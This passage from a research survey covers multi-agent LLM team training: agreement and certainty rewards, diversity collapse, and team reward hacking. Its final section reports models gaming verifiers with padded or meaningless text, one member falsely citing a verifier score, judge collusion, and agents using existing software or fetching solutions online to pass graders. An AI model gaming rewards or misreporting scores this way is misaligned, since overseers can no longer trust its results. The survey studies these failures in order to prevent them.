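*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* contains weak evidence of the same pattern. The researchers repeatedly sampled answers from a single model and measured consistency, the share that matched its most common answer. If accuracy is the share of samples that were right, consistency can exceed it only if the most common answer to some questions was wrong. The gap between the two widened in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. For Llama 3B on MathQA, with full numerical precision and a longer token limit, consistency rose from 49.5% to 68.5% and accuracy from 45.1% to 60.9%. The increases in the gap are small, and fewer unreadable answers could explain part of them.

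Rewarding agreement without any discussion was riskier. The researchers also used GRPO to reward a model for matching the majority of its own independent answers. Accuracy rose in six of eight cases, but on GSM8K it fell from 72.8% to 50.5% for Llama 3B and from 67.8% to 54.3% for Llama 8B. They don't report whether the models had settled on wrong answers.

### Rewarding certainty

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, start from the finding that untrained teams tend to be uncertain when they are wrong. On GSM8K, their score for a team's overall uncertainty averaged 0.67 in failed debates and 0.09 in successful ones. Their training method, UDPO (uncertainty-driven policy optimization), combines four rewards:

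- **stability**, for members that rarely change their answers;
- **agreement**, for pairs of members that give the same answer, averaged over all rounds and the opening answers;
- **confidence**, for a final vote that is unanimous and would survive the loss of any one member;
- **correctness**, for a majority vote that matches the known answer.

The weights vary by member, and unstable members get more weight on the first three. Because the agreement reward averages over the whole debate, early agreement earns more than late agreement. This can make it costly to defend a right answer. Suppose one of five members starts with the right answer and the other four share a wrong one. With five rounds of discussion, the formulas give:

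| What the member does | Stability | Agreement | Confidence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in at once | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |
| Holds out and persuades nobody | 1 | 0.60 | below 0.67 | 0 |
| Holds out and persuades everyone by the next round | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |

When all the rewards have equal weight, a member who gives in to the others receives 2.88, while one who holds out without persuading them receives less than 2.27. If the member has a 20% chance of persuading the others, holding out gives a higher expected reward only if correctness has at least 2.6 times the weight of each other reward.

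Despite this tension, Tang and colleagues report large gains. On GSM8K, five-member teams scored 68.4% without training and 92.3% with UDPO. Two older multi-agent training methods, MAPPO and RMAAC, reached 73.6% and 75.8%. UDPO also raised accuracy from 71.8% to 88.7% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and from 75.4% to 91.5% on CommonsenseQA.

The certainty rewards' contribution is harder to determine. The untrained team's 68.4% is a weak baseline, since a single trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.5% on GSM8K in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. When Tang and colleagues removed one certainty reward at a time, accuracy on GSM8K fell to between 84.8% and 88.2%, and removing the agreement reward lowered it least. That experiment did not include a team trained on correctness alone.

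Another set of their results is hard to reconcile with these gains. When they grouped questions by how uncertain the untrained team was, the average improvement was largest in the most uncertain group, at 18.3 points. Yet the five-member teams improved by an average of 19.0 points across the three tests. The two analyses may have used different settings.

Training a team to be certain could also make its uncertainty less useful as a warning of mistakes. The averages aren't enough to tell whether this happened. After UDPO, average uncertainty on GSM8K was 0.058 and 7.7% of answers were wrong. If those wrong answers still had an average uncertainty of 0.67, they would account for 0.052 of the 0.058, so high uncertainty may still have been a useful warning.

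### Rewarding changes for the better

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPORL*, add rewards for useful revisions to the discussion team described in the first section. The reward depends on how a member changes its answer and whether most of the others were right before the change:

| Member's change | Others mostly right | Others mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | +*α*₁ | +*α*₀ |
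| Right to wrong | −*α*₁ | −*α*₀ |

The reward applies only to the revised answer, so a member gains nothing by opening with a wrong answer that is easy to correct. Two further settings, *β*₀ and *β*₁, reward a member when the majority's answer improves and penalize it when that answer gets worse. With *β*₀, even a member with a wrong answer can earn a reward, because its attempt might have contained a useful idea, though the reward doesn't measure whether it did.

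Park and colleagues tested the revision rewards in discussions of two turns. The table gives the rates they report for each kind of change, although they don't define the denominators:

| Setting | Right to wrong, others right | Right to wrong, others wrong | Wrong to right, others wrong | Wrong to right, others right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision reward | 5.29% | 5.63% | 12.44% | 22.86% |
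| *α*₁ = 2 | 2.70% | 5.21% | 12.59% | 21.94% |
| *α*₀ = 2 | 5.00% | 5.63% | 12.41% | 22.72% |

Setting *α*₁ to 2 made members about half as likely to abandon a right answer that most of the others shared. It also made them slightly less likely to adopt a right answer from the others.

The *α*₀ reward is the one aimed at premature agreement, since it penalizes a member for giving up a right answer when most of the others are wrong. It left the rate of such changes at 5.63%. The paper reports a 2.6% improvement in the balance between good and bad changes, but this depends on a baseline of 0.0661. The table's entries give a baseline of 0.0681, which would mean the balance got slightly worse.

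Setting *β*₀ to 2 made all four kinds of change to the majority rarer, whether or not they improved its answer. The members may have become more stubborn as well as more careful.

The broader evidence for the method is better. Park and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on one kind of task and tested three-member teams on another. They trained only the turns after the first, so both teams started at the same accuracy. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

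| Trained on → tested on | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI → GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| ANLI → GSM8K | Trained | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K → ANLI | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| GSM8K → ANLI | Trained | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

Without a discussion, the trained models answered GSM8K questions no better than the untrained model (60.4% and 61.1%, compared with 60.9%). This suggests they had learned to make better use of each other's messages. They also changed right answers to wrong ones less often than before training.

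Good examples were not enough to teach a model to discuss well. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate 1,280 successful discussions chosen from 12,800, and accuracy fell by 11.1 points at the second turn and 11.4 at the third.

The team members get their main reward from a verifier that judged answers correctly in 91 to 92% of cases. They found ways to exploit the verifier, and a later section describes them.

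### Practising on conflicting answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, train a single model to handle disagreement, then use copies of it as a team. This is not joint training, but it avoids the cost of running a full discussion for every update. The method, SDRL, has four steps:

1. The model answers a mathematics problem eight times. The trainer discards the problem if all the answers are right or all are wrong.
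2. The trainer selects two responses, either at random or from the two most common answers.
3. The model reads both responses and answers the problem again four or eight times, depending on its size.
4. Every answer, before and after reading, earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

This reward doesn't favor agreement. When the trainer uses the two most common answers, it shuffles their order so the model can't learn to prefer whichever comes first.

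The researchers compared SDRL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains the model only to answer alone. Teams of five copies then took four mathematics tests with one round of discussion. The table gives their average accuracy, using the two most common answers for SDRL:

| Model | Training | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | DAPO | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SDRL | 34.1% | 35.8% |
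| Qwen3-4B | DAPO | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | SDRL | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SDRL | 56.7% | 61.6% |

These averages give a 30-question test as much weight as MATH500. If every question counts equally, discussion raised the 8B SDRL team's score by about 1.3 points and lowered the DAPO team's by about 1.2. SDRL also generated more responses per problem during training, which may explain some of its lead.

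Liu and colleagues use a simple model of belief to explain why a member has to judge its peers' answers instead of just counting them. Suppose a member starts with 10 units of belief, 6 of them on the right answer. It reads the answers of four peers, each right 60% of the time, and adds one unit for each peer's answer. On average, 8.4 of its 14 units are now on the right answer, which is still 60%, so counting the answers hasn't changed its expected accuracy.

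If the member also examines the arguments and adds 2 units of its own, with 80% of them on the right answer, the right answer has 10 units out of 16, or 62.5%. SDRL aims to improve this second step, in which the member examines the arguments. A reward for agreement could instead train the member to give each peer's vote more weight. If each vote counted for 3 units, the right answer would have only 61.7%, because the extra votes would dilute the result of the member's own examination.

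The model also predicts smaller gains in later rounds, because members' beliefs then rest on more accumulated evidence and each new piece changes those beliefs less. With both SDRL and DAPO, accuracy on three of the four tests rose in the early rounds and then declined. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the members' answers becoming more alike.

### Choosing to persist, revise or concede

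A trainer can also ask each member to state, before it replies, whether it will keep its answer, revise it by working through the problem again, or concede to a peer. Training then reinforces the choices that lead to right answers.

Suppose the member's answer has a 40% chance of being right, the peer's has 50%, and new work would raise the member's chance to 65%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and the trainer subtracts 0.1 for the extra text, the expected reward is 0.40 for persisting, 0.50 for conceding and 0.55 for revising. If the trainer added a bonus of 0.1 for agreement and the revised answer was unlikely to match the peer's, conceding would have the highest expected reward, at 0.60.

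The recorded choices make premature agreement easier to notice. If members concede more often as training proceeds but don't correct more wrong answers, they are probably giving in too easily. A member may choose "revise" and then copy its peer anyway, so the tester still has to compare the answers.

### Choosing the rewards

Members should answer alone before they read one another's messages, and the trainer should reward these opening answers for being correct so that members keep putting effort into them. UDPO's agreement reward includes the opening answers, so members can also earn it by learning to start with the same answer.

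The safest main reward for the discussion is correctness on questions with known answers. If most questions have no known answer, a trainer can use the majority answer as the label, but should first check its accuracy for each kind of question on a sample with an answer key. A majority that is right 68% of the time overall may be wrong most of the time on one topic, and training would then reinforce its mistakes there.

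A penalty for abandoning right answers can make members stubborn if it is larger than the reward for correcting wrong ones. With a reward of 1 for a correction and a penalty of *k* for abandoning a right answer, switching pays when

chance that the peer is right > *k* × chance that the member is right.

Suppose the member has a 20% chance of being right and the peer 50%. With *k* = 1, the member should switch. With *k* = 3, it should keep its answer, because 0.5 is less than 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, even though switching would more than double its chance of being right. Equal rewards and penalties, as in Park and colleagues' design, avoid this bias.

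Even with equal amounts, the trainer should use the four-way count from the previous section to check that members still accept good corrections. If the team loses fewer correct majorities but also fixes fewer wrong ones, the members may have stopped changing their answers in response to each other.

### Evidence that joint training increases wrong consensus

Joint training could plausibly make agents more likely to agree on wrong answers, but the evidence that it does so is weak. None of the experiments described here reports the number of unanimous wrong answers before and after training.

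The closest result comes from Tang and colleagues, who tested five-member teams in which one to three members deliberately introduced subtle errors. They had trained one team with MAPPO to reach consensus. When one member introduced errors on CommonsenseQA, this team's members disagreed less than those of an untrained team (0.172 compared with 0.205), but the team was less accurate (58.0% compared with 63.2%). This is what one would expect if training had taught the members to accept a bad answer.

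However, this happened in only one of nine comparisons. In the other eight, the MAPPO team disagreed less and was more accurate. The 58.0% looks out of line, because the same team scored 56.9% even when two members introduced errors. Lower disagreement also doesn't show that the team was unanimous when it was wrong.

A direct test would be to train two teams from the same starting model, one with a reward for agreement and one with a reward for correctness alone, and then count each team's unanimous wrong answers on new questions. If the true rates of such answers were 10% and 5%, about 430 questions per team would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training each team several times would help show whether the reward caused the difference, since results can also vary between runs with the same reward.

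## Team members that reason alike

A majority vote corrects a mistake only if most of the other members avoid it. Members that reason alike tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps a homogenized team less than it helps a more varied team of the same size.

### How many independent votes a team has

For a team of *n* members, the effective number of independent votes is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

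where *r* is the correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. Five members with *r* = 0.6 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 votes. Adding members soon stops helping. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out, the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 here even with a thousand members.

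*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. Each member scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is its chance of being right. The average score of *n* independent members has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A correlation of *r* between members' scores multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the average is as noisy as one taken over fewer independent members.

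The derivation assumes that all members are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also describes how much the average vote varies, which doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) models a team in which, with probability *r*, all members copy one shared answer, and otherwise they answer independently. If each member is right 70% of the time and *r* is 0.6, a majority of five is right about 75% of the time, and a very large team reaches 82%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models errors caused by a difficulty that all members share. With the same accuracy and correlation of errors, a very large team reaches only about 72%, although the formula gives both very large teams 1.7 votes.

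A tester also has to use the correlation between the models' errors in the formula, not the correlation between their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 between the answers of five models, which gives 1.6 effective votes. By this method, five perfect models would count as one vote, because they would always give the same answers.

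### One model in several roles

*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) tests how much role prompts change the reasoning of a single model. Patel gave 100 GSM8K questions to three copies of Qwen2.5-14B, prompted as a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. Each copy wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning without seeing the others' work. Patel then compared the texts with an encoder, a small model like the one Zhang and colleagues used to group similar steps.

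The average cosine similarity was 0.888 out of a possible 1. The effective rank, which measures how many directions the three texts span, was 2.17 out of 3. On harder problems from MATH-500, the similarity was slightly higher, at about 0.90.

The measurements don't establish Patel's conclusion that such a team has roughly the diversity of two independent attempts. All three texts discuss the same problem, so they would be similar even if the members reasoned differently. The experiment doesn't compare the team with three different models, or with three runs under one prompt, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.888 comes from sharing a model. The count also depends on the formula. The Vendi score, another measure of the effective number of different texts, would be about 1.4 for three texts this similar.

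Changing the encoder raised the similarity to 0.908. It also removed the apparent benefit of a voting rule that gives more weight to members whose reasoning is unusual. With the first encoder, that rule had scored 87%, compared with 84% for an ordinary vote among five samples from one model. When Patel repeated the experiment, both scored 85%.

### Training narrows the range of solutions

Reinforcement learning can make copies more alike by teaching the model to solve each problem in one way. Suppose a model uses method A in 45% of attempts and method B in 30%, both always correct, and fails in the remaining 25%. The average reward is 0.75. In a simple model where training adjusts one number per method, the expected push on each is its probability times the amount by which its reward beats the average:

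- method A: 0.45 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.11;
- method B: 0.30 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.08.

Training can increasingly favor one method over another that is just as good. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove that in a simplified version of this situation, GRPO eventually settles on a single method. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents complete collapse, but it can't create more variety than that model had. If team members share one set of weights, they can all lose a method at the same time.

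d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this narrowing in single models. They built five kinds of problem with many valid solutions, such as coloring a graph, and wrote programs that check both whether a solution is right and which one it is. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with three versions of reinforcement learning, five times each. The chance that two correct answers used different solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the starkest case, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, and one trained version managed this on only 22.

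Reinforcement learning is not always the stage that does most of the narrowing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored:

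| Version | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think version was trained to imitate the reasoning of just two other models, while the Instruct version's examples came from more sources. That may explain their different losses in the first stage, though the researchers also started Instruct from the Think model. The 93% in the last row is less encouraging than it looks because training had changed those models little. They scored 50 to 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model. Still, a trainer should measure variety before joint training begins, because the starting model may already have lost most of it.

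### Discussion pulls members together

Even members built on different models can lose their differences once they read each other's work. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, tested teams made from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on optimization problems that a program can score. None of the teams had trained together. They compared each team with the same members working independently on an equal budget. The first two columns of figures give the average gain or loss from interaction over eight tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two leave out one task, a problem named after Paul Erdős, and are calculated from the paper's rounded results for each task.

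| Team design | One model | Mixed models | One model, without Erdős | Mixed models, without Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each member revises the last solution | +0.051 | −0.024 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Solver, reviewer and refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Debate, then a merged solution | +0.012 | −0.078 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Independent proposals, then a merged solution | +0.012 | +0.016 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

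The averages over all eight tasks fit the researchers' account, in which reading complete solutions helps similar members and harms different ones. But for the chain and the reviewing team, nearly the whole effect comes from the Erdős problem, and only the debate result holds when that task is excluded. GPT-4o always proposed the same trivial constant for that problem, which happened to score best. A mixed team could select that constant if its members worked independently, but could lose it if they kept revising.

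The direct evidence of convergence is also weaker than the paper's main text suggests. The main text reports that the average distance between members' solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 after. According to the appendix, these figures compare independent proposals with merged ones, and the distance for debate was 0.312. On one problem, however, the distance between successive solutions fell from 0.956 to 0.479 for the mixed debate team, but only from 0.950 to 0.891 for the single-model team. The mixed team's larger drop could mean that its members were copying each other, or only that they had less left to revise.

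In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied prompted teams that wrote research proposals. They ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics for each team design, mostly with DeepSeek-V3, and measured the proposals' diversity with the Vendi score. Teams of junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08, while teams of experts from different fields scored 4.65. A model rated the experts' proposals slightly higher in quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88 for the junior researchers' proposals.

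Larger teams added little variety. The Vendi score rose only from about 3.1 with three members to about 3.3 with seven, so the score per member fell from 1.03 to 0.47. These scores compare the final proposals of separate discussions, so they show that some team designs keep arriving at similar ideas, but they don't measure how alike the members of one team are. Within a single discussion, the ideas spread out over the rounds, even as the team settled on a general direction.

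### Measuring how alike the members are

The easiest measure is the similarity of the members' reasoning, calculated with an encoder, as Patel did. It can match human judgment fairly well. When Chen and colleagues asked five experts which of two sets of proposals was more varied, the Vendi score matched their choice in 87% of cases. A tester should also calculate the same score for several runs of one member under one prompt, since a similarity of 0.9 means little without a baseline.

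Team members can word their answers differently while reasoning the same way. Suppose a $50 shirt goes up by 20% and then down by 20%. One member writes an equation, another explains in words and the third makes a table, but all three assume that the changes cancel out and answer $50 instead of $48. Measures that count different words would rate this team as varied. Training can produce the same pattern. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Comparing meanings does not fully solve this problem, since an encoder can also rate the three explanations as different because they are presented differently.

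Counting distinct solution methods gets closer to the reasoning. For arithmetic problems, Dang and colleagues compared the sequence of operations in each solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues use the probability that two correct answers come from different methods:

1 − (sum of the squared shares of each method).

If six of eight correct answers use one method and two use another, the result is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. An even split would give 0.5. This measure doesn't depend on accuracy, so it can show that a model uses few methods even when it is nearly always right. GPT-5.6 Sol colored all 128 graphs correctly in each of eight attempts, but used an average of only 1.16 different colorings per graph.

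Members that use different methods may still fail on the same questions, so a tester also needs to measure how correlated their errors are. One way is to mark each member right or wrong on the same questions, then correlate the marks for every pair. Some correlation is unavoidable when questions differ in difficulty. If members are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% on the other half, and are otherwise independent, their errors have a correlation of 0.19. Running one member twice on the same questions gives a baseline. If two different members' errors are just as correlated, their roles or separate weights have not made their errors more independent.

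Shared wrong answers harm a vote most. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. If two members answer 100 questions, are both right on 60, and give the same wrong answer on 15, the result is 15/40, or 37.5%. All measures of shared error need a large enough sample of errors, and a member that is right 95% of the time makes only about ten mistakes on 200 questions.

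### Separate weights and different families

Copies of one model can develop different habits if each has its own weights and learns from its own examples. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) takes this approach. For instance, a trainer could teach one copy from algebraic solutions and another from solutions that list the possibilities. The separate data matters because copies that start from the same weights and learn from the same examples are likely to stay similar.

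A later result from d'Aliberti and colleagues gives some support for using separate models. Two independent models tended to settle on different solutions, so mixing their answers covered more solutions than either model gave alone. But separate models mean more to maintain, and each copy learns from less data. For example, five copies that divide a fixed set of examples get a fifth each. If that makes every copy less accurate, the vote may get worse even though the errors are less correlated.

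Using models from different families makes a team more varied without extra training, but the models are less independent than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of such questions, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, so a team made up of the strongest model from each family may be less varied than it appears.

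Ann and colleagues tested whether mixing model families helps, using 120 runs on three tasks. Mixed teams scored 0.188 higher on the 0-to-1 scale than teams of one model. Excluding the Erdős problem, the advantage was only 0.014, well within what chance could produce. Mixing families also makes joint training harder, because the members can't share weights.

### Rewards for distinct methods

A team learns to use different methods only if the reward makes them worthwhile. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) examines how this depends on the way a trainer combines members' results into a reward. Suppose each of two methods solves a different half of the problems. If the reward is the mean of two members' scores, the team averages 0.5 across the problems whether they use the same method or different ones. If the reward is 1 whenever either member succeeds,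 using different methods raises that average from 0.5 to 1.

The trainer can also reward variety directly. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity score to the correctness reward, with a fixed weight for each. The paper lists as a benefit that training can then learn from groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. With GRPO, the all-wrong groups are a problem. Suppose four answers are all wrong, and their weighted diversity scores are 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. GRPO divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, which gives the most unusual wrong answer an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single right answer among three wrong ones would receive.

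*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) avoids this by giving wrong answers no value. It credits each attempt for how much it adds to the range of correct reasoning in its group, so a second attempt that repeats an approach earns less than the first. The paper trains a single model and treats its attempts as a team, but the same calculation could apply to the members of an actual team.

d'Aliberti and colleagues leave the reward alone. They save one correct example of every solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally, so a rare solution gets as much practice as a common one. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, their main version had nearly twice the variety of ordinary training and was 90% more likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts. It also did better on average than the diversity rewards they tried, which mostly helped on particular kinds of problem.

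Part of that gain may come from the extra training on saved examples. When the researchers instead trained the model on solutions in proportion to how often it found them, variety fell but overall accuracy was about the same. The method also needs a program that can tell one solution from another, which is hard to write for essays or plans. It can only preserve solutions the model has already found.

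### Answers before any exchange

The simplest fix is to have every member answer before it reads anything from the others, since this changes only the order of work. Chen and colleagues found that teams started with the most varied ideas when members wrote theirs down first. In experiments by Ann and colleagues, interaction lowered the average score of mixed teams in every design except the one with independent proposals.

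The team then needs a good way to choose among the proposals. On problems with a scoring program, merging the proposals worked no better than taking the best one, and on five of seven tasks the merging model copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time. Without such a program, the team has to use a vote or a judge, and shared errors again make a vote less reliable. Having copies of one model answer independently also only preserves the differences between them and doesn't add new ones.

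### When convergence improves the result

Becoming more alike helps a team when its members give up worse solutions for better ones. In one of Ann and colleagues' debates, a member began with an original but poorly executed construction. After the exchange, the team switched to a standard one, and its error score fell from 597 to 157.

Convergence helped most when members could easily find and repair a fault. In the knapsack problem, a solution has to stay under a weight limit, so a critic only needs to add up the weights and suggest what to remove. Mixed debate teams produced a valid solution in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for teams of one model. Another task was to find a large set of numbers with no three evenly spaced, and violations of that rule are much harder to spot. The mixed teams succeeded in none of 10 runs on this task, while the single-model teams succeeded in 6.

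Training can likewise reduce variety by removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of varied correct answers by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On the programming test HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from dropping wrong programs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 83% remained. If team members become more alike, a trainer should make the same comparison before trying to fix it, because on a task like HumanEval a reward for variety could bring the wrong answers back.

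## Raising the team's score without doing the task

A single model can hack its reward by finding a weakness in whatever scores its work. A team can do the same, and it often has more to exploit because trainers may also reward members for sending messages, reviewing work or delegating it. Those rewards can rise while the team's results stay the same.

Suppose each member receives a reward of 1 if the team's program is correct, plus 0.2 if a teammate approves that member's code. If members go from approving half of each other's code to approving all of it, each member's average reward rises by 0.1. The team would have to raise its success rate by 10 percentage points to gain as much from writing better programs.

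Members can also copy a shortcut from a teammate. Under a shared reward, one member's shortcut raises the advantage of everything the team wrote in that rollout, including any objections to the shortcut.

### Five kinds of team reward hacking

Zhang lists five kinds and says that published work has directly measured at least two, without identifying them. The evidence for each is uneven:

| Kind | Reward that invites it | Evidence |
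|---|---|---|
| Spurious parallelism | A bonus for starting workers | Suspected in Kimi K2.5, but other explanations fit |
| Free-riding or laziness | One reward for the whole team | Measured in ReMA, whose solver lost nearly all its influence |
| Communication padding | A judge's score for each message | Reported in debates, without rates |
| Needless tool calls | A reward for each successful call | Zarov and colleagues found and fixed rewards that grew with the number of calls, but give no rates |
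| Verifier collusion | Approval from a similar language model | Mostly suspected |

Free-riding fits the list only loosely, because a team with an idle member may still do the task. Two of the systems in Zhang's survey reward tool calls according to the task's outcome, so a successful call alone brings no reward.

Each added reward gives the team another way to raise its score, and often only the reward for the final result is checked against a known answer. Zhang noticed that reported gains tend to be smaller for methods with many added rewards than for methods with few. Zhang treats this only as a hypothesis because the methods were tested on different tasks and compared with different baselines.

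### Answers written for the verifier

Park and colleagues found several hacks while training their discussion team, whose main reward is a verifier's estimate that an answer is correct. The estimate lies between 0 and 1, and they gave −10 to any response without a marked final answer. They then added a countermeasure for each new hack:

| What members wrote | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Very short answers with little reasoning | A penalty below 50 tokens |
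| Meaningless text that reached the minimum length | A prompt that checks for reasoning, whether or not the answer is right |
| The same few tokens over and over | −10 for more than three repeats in a row, except in numbers |
| Stray words or punctuation after the final answer | A penalty for any text after it |

The meaningless text appeared only on ANLI, the language test, and shows how fixing one hack can lead to another. It may have worked because the verifier estimates correctness after every token, so extra tokens change the input to its final estimate. Park and colleagues say the countermeasures made hacking much rarer but give no rates. They measured the team's accuracy against known answers, so hacking the verifier can't explain the gains.

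Members of this team also read the verifier's scores for earlier answers, so they can fake those too. In one example, a member wrote that the verifier had given its answer 0.932, when the real score was 0.13. This member was untrained, so it had not learned to do this from training, but a teammate could still have believed the false score.

### When a judge stops being informative

The verifier judged answers correctly in 91 to 92% of cases, but many of the answers it approves can still be wrong when the questions are hard. Suppose it correctly judges 91% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones. If members answer correctly 60% of the time, about 6% of the answers it approves are wrong. If they answer correctly only 10% of the time, 47% of the approved answers are wrong, and training reinforces them. Training can also make the verifier less accurate by moving the members toward answers it misjudges,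 even if the verifier never changes.

A judge from the same model family may share the members' mistakes from the start. Park and colleagues built their default verifier on the same model as their members because a verifier trained on answers from a different base model failed to learn. They did train the verifier and the team on separate questions, which reduces the risk that members exploit answers the verifier has memorized.

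The risk is greater if the judge keeps learning from the team's reward. Suppose 60% of answers are right throughout, and both the members and the judge earn more when the judge approves:

| | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Approves overall | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 20% | 62% | 87% |
| Late in training | 98% | 90% | 95% | 62% |

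The team's score rises from 62% to 95% even though none of its answers have improved, and the judge's approval is now almost no evidence of correctness. Zhang calls this collusion, but it doesn't require intent on either side. One remedy in Zhang's survey trains the critic against a program that checks formal proofs. Where no such program exists, a trainer can regularly test the judge on fresh answers from the current team that people have marked, since an old set won't contain the team's newest tricks. Using a judge from another model family helps only partly, because different families also share errors.

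### Avalon-M1's audit of its training tasks

Zarov and colleagues audited their 147 training environments throughout the run. Every one to three days they searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for suspicious actions and large clusters of identical scores. They also reconstructed what the three best sessions in each environment had submitted. They merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, though many of these dealt with crashes and broken tasks. The fixes for reward hacks fall into six overlapping groups:

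| Weakness | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed the reference answer or hidden test names | 60 |
| One constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| A build-from-scratch task accepted work done by existing software | 15 |
| Members could find the solution in files or online, or alter what the grader relied on | 14 |
| The reward favored activity, or passive play scored as well as active play | 11 |
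| A table of stored outputs could replace a working program | 2 |

These are counts of weak environments, so they don't show how often teams exploited them.

In the build-from-scratch tasks, the organisation had to write a complete system, such as a database or compiler, in a given language. Some submissions passed the work to existing software instead. For example, a server supposedly written in Rust started another one written in Python. The trainers had set up an isolation measure to prevent this, but it never worked, and the grader kept running without it. The trainers now inspect the source code and the build before running anything.

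In a compiler-writing task, one hack scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. If one rollout in a group of 16 scored 1,247 and the other 15 scored 289, GRPO would give the hack an advantage of +3.87 and each honest rollout an advantage of −0.26. Training would then reinforce the hack and discourage the best honest work.

When trainers blocked one hack, team members often found another. After the trainers removed solutions from one environment's files, members in 24 of 66 sessions fetched them from the internet. The average score was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest. Zarov and colleagues therefore advise trainers to enforce the property they want, such as that a program is really new, instead of blocking each hack as it appears.

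They also recommend checking before training that trivial strategies, such as giving a constant answer, submitting nothing or taking no action, score about zero. In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the score that a constant answer earns, which was 75% of the best honest score. Tighter checks also have drawbacks. Some blocked honest programs, and a grading failure that returns zero trains the team to avoid whatever it was doing at the time. The audit covers only Avalon-M1's own run, so it can't show whether a team finds more hacks than a single model would.

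### How a shortcut spreads

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether one model's hack can spread to others. They made two source models, from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, in three steps:

1. They trained each model on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described ways to make a test program report false success and called them misaligned.
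2. They fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations, leaving out any that mentioned the tricks.
3. They ran 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 hard programming problems, rewarding the model for passing a test program that the tricks could fool.

They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one. They checked 400 of these by hand and confirmed that all were hacks.

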